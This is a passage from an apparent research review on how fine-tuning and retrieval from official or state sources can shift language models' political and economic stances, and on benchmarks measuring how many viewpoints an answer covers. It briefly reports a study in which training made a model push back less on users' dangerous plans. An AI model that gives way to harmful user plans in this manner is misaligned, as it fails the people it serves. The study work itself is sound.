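|---|---:|---:|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
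| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the English collection ended only slightly higher than it began, while independent public broadcasters had almost vanished from it. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. An earlier change, in 2016, came from a real increase in controlled content. The labels reflect outlets' status in 2025, but labels from 2022 show a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent.

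Financial text could change in the same way. Ministries and central banks want the public to read their pages, while many financial newspapers charge for theirs and have reason to block crawlers. If more newspapers did so, the official share of freely available financial text would grow even if officials wrote no more than they do now. This is an inference, because the dataset covers news outlets but not ministries' websites.

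State media supply a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8 percent in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, compared with 0.2 percent in Chinese. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64 percent from CulturaX partly because it counts only pages on the outlets' own websites, not copied wording elsewhere. A high share does not always mean government control. State media supply 7.7 percent of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and all of those come from independent outlets.

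Li and colleagues also tested retrieval from state media. They used 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, written in the languages of the countries that claim them. For each question, the system retrieved the most relevant state media articles for the model to use. The articles came either only from the country whose language the question was in or from a pool that included every claimant's state media.

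Training on articles from one country moved the models' answers toward that country's claims and made their answers to the same question conflict more across languages. Articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers, had a stronger effect than articles in the local language. Training on the claimants' combined articles made all four models more consistent and less biased. A bank assistant that retrieves only central bank documents is similar to a model trained on one country's articles, and adding documents from the central bank's critics would be equivalent to combining the claimants' articles.

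However, pooling produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. Overall, retrieval from state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while retrieval from Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia result is not quite a fair comparison, because Wikipedia supplied both the retrieved text and the reference answers. But the drop from pooling suggests that adding opposing sources can make a model worse at questions that have a correct answer, such as who currently administers a territory or what a tax rule requires.

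The four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting documents better. The questions also forced each model to name a single country, so they can't show whether an assistant given both sides of a dispute over bond purchases would describe both.

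## Whether a small fine-tuning set can change a model's views

Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers by continuing its pretraining on thousands of plain articles. JaFIn is an instruction-tuning set of 1,490 questions with answers. Several experiments since 2024 suggest that a set this small can change a model's opinions, at least when the training answers take a side. They contradict a common view among AI researchers that such a set teaches a model only how to format its answers and which vocabulary to use, while knowledge and opinions come from pretraining. On that view, JaFIn could make a model write like a ministry without adopting the ministry's views.

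### Two experiments from 2024

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics in US politics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then labelled the tuned models' answers, which gave each model a score on each topic:

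$$S = \frac{\text{right-leaning answers} - \text{left-leaning answers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

The models generally started left of center. After right-leaning training, some scores rose by nearly 2, the largest change the scale allows, and GPT-3.5 moved especially far on the economy. The shift also spread to topics outside the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

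The team trained Llama 2 on answers about gender and sexuality, then tested it on three other topics to find out how few samples could shift its views. A hundred left-leaning samples moved its scores on the economy and race close to −1, and its score on immigration to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning samples moved its scores on the economy and race clearly to the right but barely affected immigration. Adding more samples had a diminishing effect on most topics.

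These scores may overstate how much an ordinary user would notice. The team prompted the models for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology." They allowed a neutral position, but the wording may have made the models more likely to take a side. The labels also didn't measure how strong an opinion was, so an answer that went from mildly left-leaning to mildly right-leaning counted as a change from −1 to 1.

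In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used larger sets. They took posts from Truth Social, a network popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning forums on Reddit. For each post, Llama 3 70B wrote an instruction that the post could answer. This gave them 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning samples. They also made sets of 2,800 and 2,300 samples, each sample pairing a preferred answer with a rejected one. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, using a *k* of 16.

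One measure was the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements that gives an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. The scores are charted over the course of training rather than listed before and after, and the charts show the models moving toward the intended side. Training on text without instructions worked less well, which suggests that the question-and-answer format JaFIn uses makes opinions easier to pass on.

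### Doubts about the Political Compass

A change in a Political Compass score is weak evidence that a model has learned opinions from its training text. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. The non-political data changed the economic or social score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political data did so in 24.

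Kamal and colleagues' finding doesn't overturn the 2024 results, because they compared political text with neutral text, not left-leaning text with right-leaning text. A general disturbance from tuning wouldn't explain why opposite training sets moved the scores in opposite directions in both 2024 experiments. But their finding is another reason to compare a model tuned on ministry pages with one tuned on other text, as well as with its base model.

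### Two hundred economics answers

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested material much closer to what a financial firm might use. They had Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 technical economics questions as a right-leaning economist, as a left-leaning one and in a balanced way. The instructions required dry academic prose and ruled out partisan vocabulary and any mention of parties or politicians. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital and the left-leaning answer stresses that capital income is concentrated among the rich, but either could appear in a respectable textbook.

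The team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health and the environment. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). The team repeated the experiment with 62 practical finance questions, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank, and with text from think-tank publications.

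| Training set | Samples | Average shift on ten subjects | Political Compass economic score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | – | −8.38 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.20 | −4.00 |
| Economics, balanced | 200 | −0.05 | −3.50 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.20 | −10.00 |
| Practical finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.13 | – |
| Practical finance, balanced | 62 | −0.01 | – |
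| Practical finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.15 | – |
| Think tanks, right-leaning | 147 | −0.07 | – |
| Think tanks, left-leaning | 92 | +0.11 | – |

The 62 finance samples produced about two-thirds to three-quarters of the shift that the 200 economics samples did. JaFIn is many times larger, so its size alone would not keep it from shifting a model's views.

Scores from judge models in other families showed shifts in the same direction, though of somewhat different sizes. The team also used questions from US opinion surveys, which don't require a judge. The original GPT-4.1 gave answers closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. After right-leaning economics training, its answers were almost equally close to both.

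The balanced economics set moved the Political Compass score slightly further right than the right-leaning set did. This fits Kamal and colleagues' doubts about the test. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics is to the right of GPT-4.1's starting position. A tuned model can therefore differ from the original because the original leaned more strongly. If a model became more favorable to the Bank of Japan after training on the bank's documents, researchers would still need to check whether it had been unfairly critical before.

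Graham and colleagues also put five training samples in the original model's prompt. On economics questions, this reproduced most of the right-leaning shift (−0.21, compared with −0.26 after training). On other subjects, the right-leaning samples had almost no effect, so the spread to those subjects depended on training. The left-leaning samples did shift answers on other subjects, though usually by less than training did. A developer could use this method to preview the effects of training with little compute, but it may miss some of the spread to other subjects.

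### Where a model's stances come from

If a few hundred samples can do this much, pretraining cannot be the whole explanation for a model's opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, nevertheless found signs that pretraining sets their direction. They sampled documents from the training data of three open models and classified each document's stance on eight policy issues. A dataset's stance on an issue was

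$$S = \frac{\text{supporting documents} - \text{opposing documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{opposing documents}}$$

Researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each worded in many ways. The correlation between the documents' stances and the models' averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

On the two economic issues, the models generally opposed both "liberal economic policy," which favors free markets, and "restrictive financial policy," which broadly means tight control of public budgets. Pythia 12B, the oldest of the three, took no clear side on budgets. The datasets leaned in the same direction as one another on both issues. Of the eight issues, only liberal economic policy had a stronger stance in the pretraining data than in the data used for later tuning.

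The budget results are the least reliable. Two people labelled 200 documents to check the classifier, and their agreement on budget policy was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was the lowest figure for any issue. Their agreement on liberal economic policy, for example, was 0.70. Unfortunately, budget policy is also the issue closest to Japan's dispute over the primary balance.

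Ceron and colleagues had data from several stages of training for one model, OLMo 3 7B. The correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 before instruction tuning, rose to 0.96 after it, and was 0.93 after a further stage that trained the model to prefer some answers over others. The model's stances kept the same direction throughout. The researchers conclude that the match between data and model is already in place after pretraining.

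There are good reasons not to read this as evidence that later training hardly matters. If tuning made every one of a model's stances twice as strong, the correlation would stay the same, because

$$\operatorname{corr}(2x, y) = \operatorname{corr}(x, y)$$

The pretraining datasets were also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's stances would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. Most importantly, OLMo 3's tuning data leaned the same way as its pretraining data, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a later dataset leans another way, as happens when a builder tunes a general model on ministry pages.

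*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. The researchers took Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that had not yet had any instruction tuning and trained them on one of two general instruction sets, either WildChat, which consists of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which consists of answers written by a language model. With WildChat, the average probability that a Llama 3 answer about immigration was neutral rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9 percent of training. With Alpaca, it rose by only 1 point, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. The same starting model acquired different stances from datasets that nobody had designed to be political. Later preference training rarely changed those stances.

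Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tends to avoid taking sides. Tuning can therefore pass on neutrality as well as opinions. But both datasets are far larger than JaFIn, and the researchers trained all of the models' weights.

### What limits the change and what increases it

The number of samples is a poor guide to how much training a model receives. A developer can repeat the samples, and each adjustment of the weights can use one sample or many. The number of adjustments is

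$$U = \frac{N \times E}{B}$$

where *N* is the number of samples, *E* the number of passes through them and *B* the number used for each adjustment. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 200 economics samples four times, one at a time, which makes 800 adjustments. Chen and colleagues' full set of 1,000 samples gave Llama 2 only about 190.

When Graham and colleagues repeated their work on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, they used LoRA and eight passes but 16 samples per adjustment, or about 100 adjustments. The shifts were much smaller, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning. The smaller number of adjustments, the model or the training method could each account for some of the difference.

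The Gemma tests also give some indication of the effects of repetition and LoRA's *k*, which limits how complex a correction the training can learn.

| *k* | Passes | Right-leaning set | Left-leaning set |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 8 | −0.020 | +0.060 |
| 64 | 4 | −0.035 | +0.073 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.039 | +0.087 |

Shifts were larger with more training passes and a larger *k*, although each figure comes from a single training run and some of the differences are tiny. JaFIn used an even lower *k*, but that value made little difference to the shift in the Chinese state news experiment, so a low *k* is not a reliable safeguard.

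The economics answers shifted the model to the right even though they contained no partisan vocabulary. The effect of tone seems to depend on the test. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the answers in a chatbot's usual friendly tone, keeping the arguments, the right-leaning shift on the ten subjects shrank from −0.20 to −0.13. On the Political Compass, however, the friendly version moved the model further to the right than the academic one.

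Uniform framing probably matters more. Each sample changes the weights in a slightly different direction. Changes that hundreds of samples share add up, while conflicting ones partly cancel out. This would help explain why the balanced answers had much less effect than the one-sided ones on the ten subjects. In JaFIn, the hundreds of samples on pension rules may have little in common politically with the finance ministry's explanations of the national debt, so any political effect they share could be weak, though nobody has measured it.

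*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of models to find out why opinions spread between topics. The researchers trained newer Llama and Qwen models on Chen and colleagues' data and compared the activity of individual neurons, a network's small computing units, between left-trained and right-trained versions. About 4 percent of neurons differed markedly whichever topic the training covered. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original, its answers moved to the right across the topics. Freezing the neurons during training reduced the spread between topics by only about 20 percent on average, so they are at most part of the mechanism.

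The spread is also hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to favor sports teams from coastal areas and another to favor southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but they gave similar answers to most of nine political questions, with no clear lean to either side. Both occasionally gave radical answers that the original model did not. A builder who tests a tuned financial model only for the lean they expect could miss a different one.

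### Partisan answers and incomplete ones

Most of these experiments used answers that argue for a side, but a ministry's FAQ page may be one-sided only in what it leaves out. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes a guide for identifying bias that covers several kinds of selective information. Without stating an opinion, an answer can cite only the facts that support one account, leave out the background a reader needs, or dwell on a policy's successes and ignore its failures.

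The think-tank sets are closest to JaFIn in form. Graham and colleagues took questions and answers from the organizations' FAQ, primer and glossary pages, left the answers unchanged and used a fixed template to turn glossary entries into questions. The right-leaning set came from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and most of it covered taxes and economic policy. Fine-tuning on it moved the model to the right on all ten subjects. In a separate test with provocative political questions, the share of answers the judge rated highly extreme rose from 0.4 to 24.7 percent. Fewer than 150 samples of published FAQ text can therefore change a model's views. But think tanks publish these pages partly to persuade readers, and some of the left-leaning set covered the same subjects as the test.

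No published experiment appears to have trained a model on omission alone. The closest used another of Graham and colleagues' datasets, 50 answers from an imaginary seller of food supplements. Every claim has research behind it, but the answers emphasize whatever helps sell the product. After training, the model pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions or harmful plans, such as abandoning medical treatment. Its average score for pushback fell from 0.74 to 0.59, where 1 means it fully challenges the user.

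The supplement answers are also enthusiastic and end by inviting the customer to buy, so the result can't be attributed to the missing facts, and tone may have been enough to cause it. The team also rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, and training on those lowered the pushback score to 0.58. This test didn't fully isolate tone either, because in the example they print, the scientific answer warns that *Listeria* bacteria can grow in a refrigerator and the wellness version leaves the warning out.

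*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) separated wording from facts more cleanly by training models on posts about bushfires in which a number varied independently of the words around it. Models trained on misleading wording asserted that people had been arrested for arson even when the posts gave the uninflated figure of 24. So a correct statistic does not stop a model from learning a false impression from the surrounding words. But these posts still put that impression into words, whereas an omission gives the model no words to copy.

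Omission could still affect a model through the point at which an answer ends. Instruction tuning normally minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the words of the training answer and the last item, *y*<sub>T</sub>, a marker that ends it. If a ministry's answer stops after explaining why a primary surplus matters, training makes the model more likely to stop there too. The probabilities of all possible next steps must add up to 1, so the chance of continuing with "However, some economists disagree" goes down. This follows from the method, but how far the habit would carry over to other questions is unknown.

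Researchers could test whether a small fine-tuning set changes a model's views by training two copies of the same model on different versions of the same FAQ answers. In one version, each answer would end with an accurate sentence about an economist's objection. In the other, it would end with an equally long sentence of neutral detail. Researchers would then ask both copies contested questions that appear in neither set, and afterward ask directly for the main criticisms. A model that had only learned to stop early should still be able to give the criticisms on request. If it dismissed them or left out the strongest ones, the omissions in its training data would have changed more than the length of its answers.

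## Measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

If training on official sources makes a model leave out critics' views, its answers should include fewer views than before, or a more one-sided selection. Exam questions cannot show this, and the Political Compass reduces opinions to two numbers. A more direct method is to list the views people hold on a question and count how many an answer includes.

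The method comes from research on Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic answer to a contested question presents every reasonable view. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing definition that counts a view as reasonable if it has some but not conclusive evidence, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

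Other researchers want a model's answers to vary in the same proportions as a population's opinions, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call distributional pluralism in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. A model that defended a central bank's bond purchases in 60 percent of its answers and criticised them in 40 percent might match public opinion exactly, but each user would still read only one side. Overton pluralism is therefore the more useful standard for a financial assistant.

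### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the field gives two formulas. Let *R* be the reference set, the list of views that researchers compare an answer with, and let *A* be the set of distinct views in the answer:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of views in a set, and *A* ∩ *R* contains the views in both. Coverage is the share of the reference views that the answer expresses, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are in the reference set. Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to report both, because a model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including unsupported ones.

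To count how many reference views an answer covers, researchers have to decide when two differently worded sentences express the same view. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to cover more views. They found that software often matched several sentences of an answer to one reference view, so they pair each view in the answer with at most one reference view, and each reference view with at most one view in the answer.

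### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, a benchmark in which people judge whether an answer represents them. They began with 60 questions. Fifteen came from Model Slant, an earlier study of political bias with 30 questions on subjects such as health care and tariffs. The team tried all 30 on 100 people and dropped those on which nearly everyone agreed, most people were neutral or few people cared. The other 45 questions came from PRISM, a collection of questions from people around the world, and concern personal values and everyday life. The team left out leading questions and any that needed specialist knowledge, so a question about central bank bond purchases would probably not have qualified.

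A representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States then answered three questions each, so about 60 people answered each question. For each question, participants wrote a short opinion and rated answers from eight models. They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten opinions from other participants.

The team used these votes to define viewpoints, adapting software from Polis, a system for large online consultations, to group people who voted alike. The number of groups varied by question because the software chose the division that separated them most clearly. Participants approved of 85 percent of the opinions from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. Some of that gap results from using the same votes to form the groups. But the method avoids relying on a language model to decide which human opinions differ.

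Participants rated how well each answer represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). An answer covered a viewpoint if the group that held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4, and a model's score was its average coverage across the 60 questions. With thresholds between 3.6 and 3.9, the order of the models changed somewhat but the top three stayed the same. OvertonBench does not measure validity, so including views that no participant held does not lower an answer's score.

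### Low scores and very small groups

Adjusted for question difficulty, the scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 0.39. Only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score only to 0.69.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a weighted version of coverage, in which each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, participants formed six groups. An answer that represented two groups would have a coverage of 0.33, but a weighted coverage of 0.66 if two-thirds of the participants belonged to those two. The average weighted score was 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models scored.

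Three of the questions were about economic policy.

| Subject | Viewpoints | Viewpoints covered, worst to best model | Participants holding the covered viewpoints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tariffs | 11 | 1 to 3 | 2% to 45% |
| Student loan debt | 8 | 0 to 3 | 0% to 50% |
| Universal basic income | 6 | 0 to 2 | 0% to 8% |

Some of these viewpoints belong to a single person. On tariffs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 each covered one viewpoint, held by 1.6 percent of participants, or one person in a group of about 60. DeepSeek V3 covered three viewpoints, held by about 10 percent of participants in total, and GPT-4.1 covered two, held by 42 percent. DeepSeek V3 has higher coverage than GPT-4.1, although its answer represented far fewer people. Unweighted coverage therefore depends heavily on how finely the software divides opinion.

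A low score also does not prove that an answer left out a view. People who share an opinion may disagree about whether an answer represents it, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues think this makes it harder for large groups to reach an average of 4.

OvertonBench doesn't compare models with people, so nobody knows whether an economist who wrote a few balanced paragraphs on tariffs would score 0.9 or 0.5. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) did make that comparison, on three creative tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. One sample of human responses covered about 0.89 of another human sample of the same size, while the models averaged 0.35 to 0.47.

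### Why a neutral answer can have low coverage

For Model Slant, people compared pairs of answers and judged which leaned further toward one US party. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study has seven models and 15 questions in common with Model Slant. Across those models, they found a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage, so the models that seemed more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints.

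With only seven models, this result cannot prove that covering many views is different from giving safe, centrist answers, although *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites it as proof. If the two qualities were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear by chance in more than a third of samples of seven. The distinction is sound even without the correlation. For example, a bank's chatbot that says only that bond purchases are "a subject of debate" is perfectly neutral but covers none of the views in that debate.

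The rankings also changed with the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the 15 political questions and, by the weighted measure, the lowest on the other 45. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions and the highest on the others. A high score on general questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would cover viewpoints on monetary policy.

### Replacing the raters with a model

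Because studies with 1,208 people are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings on the political questions. They gave it each participant's written opinion and ratings of other models' answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

The team reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores from people and scores from Gemini. However, they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept them for the other seven, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and Gemini ranked first. A researcher who used this method on a financial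 model could easily mistake a scoring error by the judge model for an effect of training.

### PluralEval: opinions from online discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference views from about 1,200 existing discussions on three Reddit forums. One is AskEconomics, which is closer to finance than most of OvertonBench. Another is about politics, and the third is about whether someone behaved badly in a personal dispute.

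Mundada and colleagues' method, PluralEval, first splits each comment into single opinions, since one comment may contain several. It then clusters the opinions and summarises each cluster as one viewpoint. A language model judges which of these viewpoints the evaluated model's response expresses. They report precision and recall, which are the same as validity and coverage.

Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80 percent of them. Most of the errors were lenient, with the judge accepting an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparisons because the judge is equally lenient with every model. This leniency would be a bigger problem in a test for viewpoint skew. If training on central bank papers led a model to replace "the purchases had a modest effect" with "the purchases had no clear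 effect", a lenient judge might count the two as the same opinion.

PluralEval also differs from ordinary use in that its prompt requests several opinions, for instance ten, in a single response. The result shows which views a model can produce on request, but a model with a strong lean may be able to produce objections and still never include them unless prompted.

The main finding is that coverage falls when users reveal their opinions. The models also got worse at judging which of two opinions was more popular, and in one test on the personal disputes, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 77.4 to 71.2 percent. Anyone testing a financial model should therefore leave the user's opinion out of the prompt or vary it deliberately.

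### An invented example and the problem of false balance

Suppose researchers ask two models whether central bank bond purchases worked, then compare the answers with a reference set of five views.

| View of the bond purchases | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| They raised output and prices substantially | Yes | Yes |
| They calmed markets in a crisis but did little afterward | No | Yes |
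| They mainly raised asset prices, which favored the wealthy | No | Yes |
| They made it too easy for governments to borrow | No | Yes |
| They had no clear effect on output | No | No |
| Other views, not in the reference set | 0 | 4 |
| **Coverage** | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| **Validity** | 1/1 = 1.0 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

The first answer shows what viewpoint skew from official text might look like. It gives only one view, and that view is respectable, so the answer gets a perfect validity score. Only the coverage score shows that four other views are missing.

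The second answer has four times the coverage, but half of its views are not in the reference set. Suppose one of them is that central banks bought the bonds as a secret step toward abolishing cash. A reader who finds this next to the argument about asset prices may think that economists take both seriously. This is false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one. Wu and Bodhwani argue for reporting validity, which in effect addresses this objection because low validity counts against the second answer.

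Validity does not detect every kind of false balance. An answer that gave one sentence to each of the five reference views would score 1.0 on both coverage and validity, even if nine economists in ten held the first view. Weighted coverage would also be 1.0, because the answer includes every view. A reviewer of PluralEval raised a similar objection, that the method mostly ignores how common each opinion is. Mundada and colleagues replied that most recent work defines Overton pluralism without weights, and that they had separately tested whether models know which opinions are popular. An answer could address the problem by stating roughly how many economists hold each view, but this would not raise its coverage or validity score.

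The other safeguard is to use these measures only on contested questions, not on ones with a single right answer, such as questions about Japan's gift tax rule. But it is not always obvious whether a question is contested. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* presents 1,139 factual claims from Wikidata where the right answer can depend on whose authority a person recognises. None of the four models tested reliably acknowledged the disputes.

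### Who decides which views belong in the reference set

The second answer's low validity might also come from a gap in the reference set. Suppose another of the answer's four extra views is that the purchases exposed taxpayers to losses when interest rates rose. That is a serious argument, and the researchers may have forgotten it. Adding it to the set would raise the second answer's coverage to 5/6, or 0.83, and its validity to 5/8, or 0.63. It would also lower the first answer's coverage to 0.17, even though neither answer has changed.

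A reference set can also hide skew if its own sources are too narrow. If the researchers had drawn it only from central bank papers, it might have contained just the first two views, and the first answer's coverage would have been 0.5. The same problem arises when an authority writes both the training data and the test.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues respond by letting the public decide. In OvertonBench, participants supply the opinions and are grouped by their votes, and those who hold a view judge whether an answer represents it. The team still calls its scores "situated measures, not universal truths," because the range of acceptable opinion differs between countries and changes over time. Wu and Bodhwani do not think any procedure removes the choice of which views count. They ask researchers to report who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how they settled disagreements,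 and suggest that different groups could have different reference sets.

Public opinion is a less convincing standard for technical financial questions. The definition of a reasonable view requires either evidence or popularity, and in finance a view can have strong evidence but little popularity. For example, a well-supported objection to the design of a bond-buying program may be known to only a few hundred economists, and a sample of 60 people would probably include none of them. Researchers could instead take views from academic papers, surveys of economists, or public comments on proposed regulations. Each of these sources has its own lean, so combining several would be safer than relying on one.

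### Comparing a model before and after financial training

General models also miss most viewpoints, so a low coverage score for a financial model would not show that training on official text caused the gaps. Researchers would need to ask the same contested questions of the base model and the model after that training, then compare their scores. They should fix the reference set of viewpoints before reading any answers, and whoever matches answers to viewpoints should not know which model wrote which answer.

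A fall in coverage would show that the answers had become narrower, which is not the same as skewed. To find a lean, researchers could sort the reference views into those favorable to the institution and those critical of it, and calculate coverage, *C*, for each kind:

$$\text{lean} = (C^{\text{fav}}_{\text{after}} - C^{\text{fav}}_{\text{before}}) - (C^{\text{crit}}_{\text{after}} - C^{\text{crit}}_{\text{before}})$$

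A positive result means that training moved the answers toward the institution's side. The figures below are also invented.

| Model | Coverage of favorable views | Coverage of critical views | Lean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.8 | 0.5 | – |
| After training, case 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After training, case 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

In case 1, the model loses both kinds of view equally, perhaps because it has learned to write short answers like those in JaFIn. In case 2, it loses only the criticism. Average coverage falls in both cases, but more in case 1, so a researcher who looked only at the average would worry more about the case 1 model, even though only the case 2 model has become skewed.

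Other factors can also change coverage, so the comparison has to hold them constant. Sakhawat and colleagues treat any measured difference as the sum of a real difference, an effect of the test method and random error. Asking each question in several wordings helps separate the real difference from the effect of the method. Sampling settings also affect coverage. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, average coverage on one task rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the share of responses resembling human ones fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

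Researchers should also collect more than one answer to each question and measure coverage both for each answer and for all of a model's answers together. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared models before and after general alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful. They labelled answers to yes-or-no questions as "yes," "no," "both" or "other." Earlier work had found that this training made answers less diverse. Lake and colleagues concluded that the trained models mostly dropped irrelevant material and combined points from several of the original model's answers into one longer answer. A single answer can therefore cover more viewpoints even if the model has no new ones to offer.

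The test would need a fairly large set of questions. With 60 questions, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the models in OvertonBench extended about 0.03 to 0.04 either side of the estimate. A test of that size would easily detect a lean of 0.3, but probably not one of a few hundredths. As in the Chinese news experiment, researchers would also need a third model trained on matched text from outside the institution.

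None of the financial projects described so far, including JaFIn, the Bank of Japan-trained model, the BIS models and the Korean corpus, has made this comparison. General research offers only parts of it. One of PluralEval's reviewers suggested testing open models before and after preference training, which Mundada and colleagues left to future work. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that developers could use their benchmark to score many versions of a model trained on different data, then have people evaluate only the best few, but they did not try this themselves. Hirano and Imajo's retrained model and its base model would be an obvious first pair to compare, but researchers would still need a reference set of views on the Bank of Japan's policies that the bank itself did not write.

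## Public comments on US regulations as a record of dissent

Many US financial rules already come with a record of views that the regulator did not write, because the law requires agencies to ask for them. Before a federal agency creates, changes or repeals a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and let anyone comment on it, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), a guide from the university's environmental and energy law program. The agency must then review the comments and respond to "significant" ones (Congressional Research Service, 2021), and it may revise the draft. It publishes its replies with the final rule, so the official text contains criticism of the regulator as well as the regulator's own case.

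### A bank capital rule and its critics

In late 2025 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), relaxed a requirement for the largest US banks. It concerns the supplementary leverage ratio:

$$\text{leverage ratio} = \frac{\text{tier 1 capital}}{\text{total leverage exposure}}$$

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The exposure covers all of a bank's assets, plus certain other commitments, regardless of risk, so a safe Treasury bond requires as much capital as a risky loan. Banks owned by the largest banking groups used to need a ratio of 6 percent to count as well capitalized. They now need 3 percent plus a buffer of at most 1 percent to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. For a bank with $1 trillion of exposure, that means at most $40 billion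 of capital, down from $60 billion.

The first paragraph of the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) attributes the change to regulators' concern that the old standards could discourage lower-risk activities such as dealing in Treasury bonds. It mentions no objections. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), describes about 40 comments. Nearly all trade associations and large banks supported the change. Advocacy groups, members of Congress and a trade group for community banks opposed it. Academics and individuals were on both sides.

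| Objection | Regulators' reply |
|---|---|
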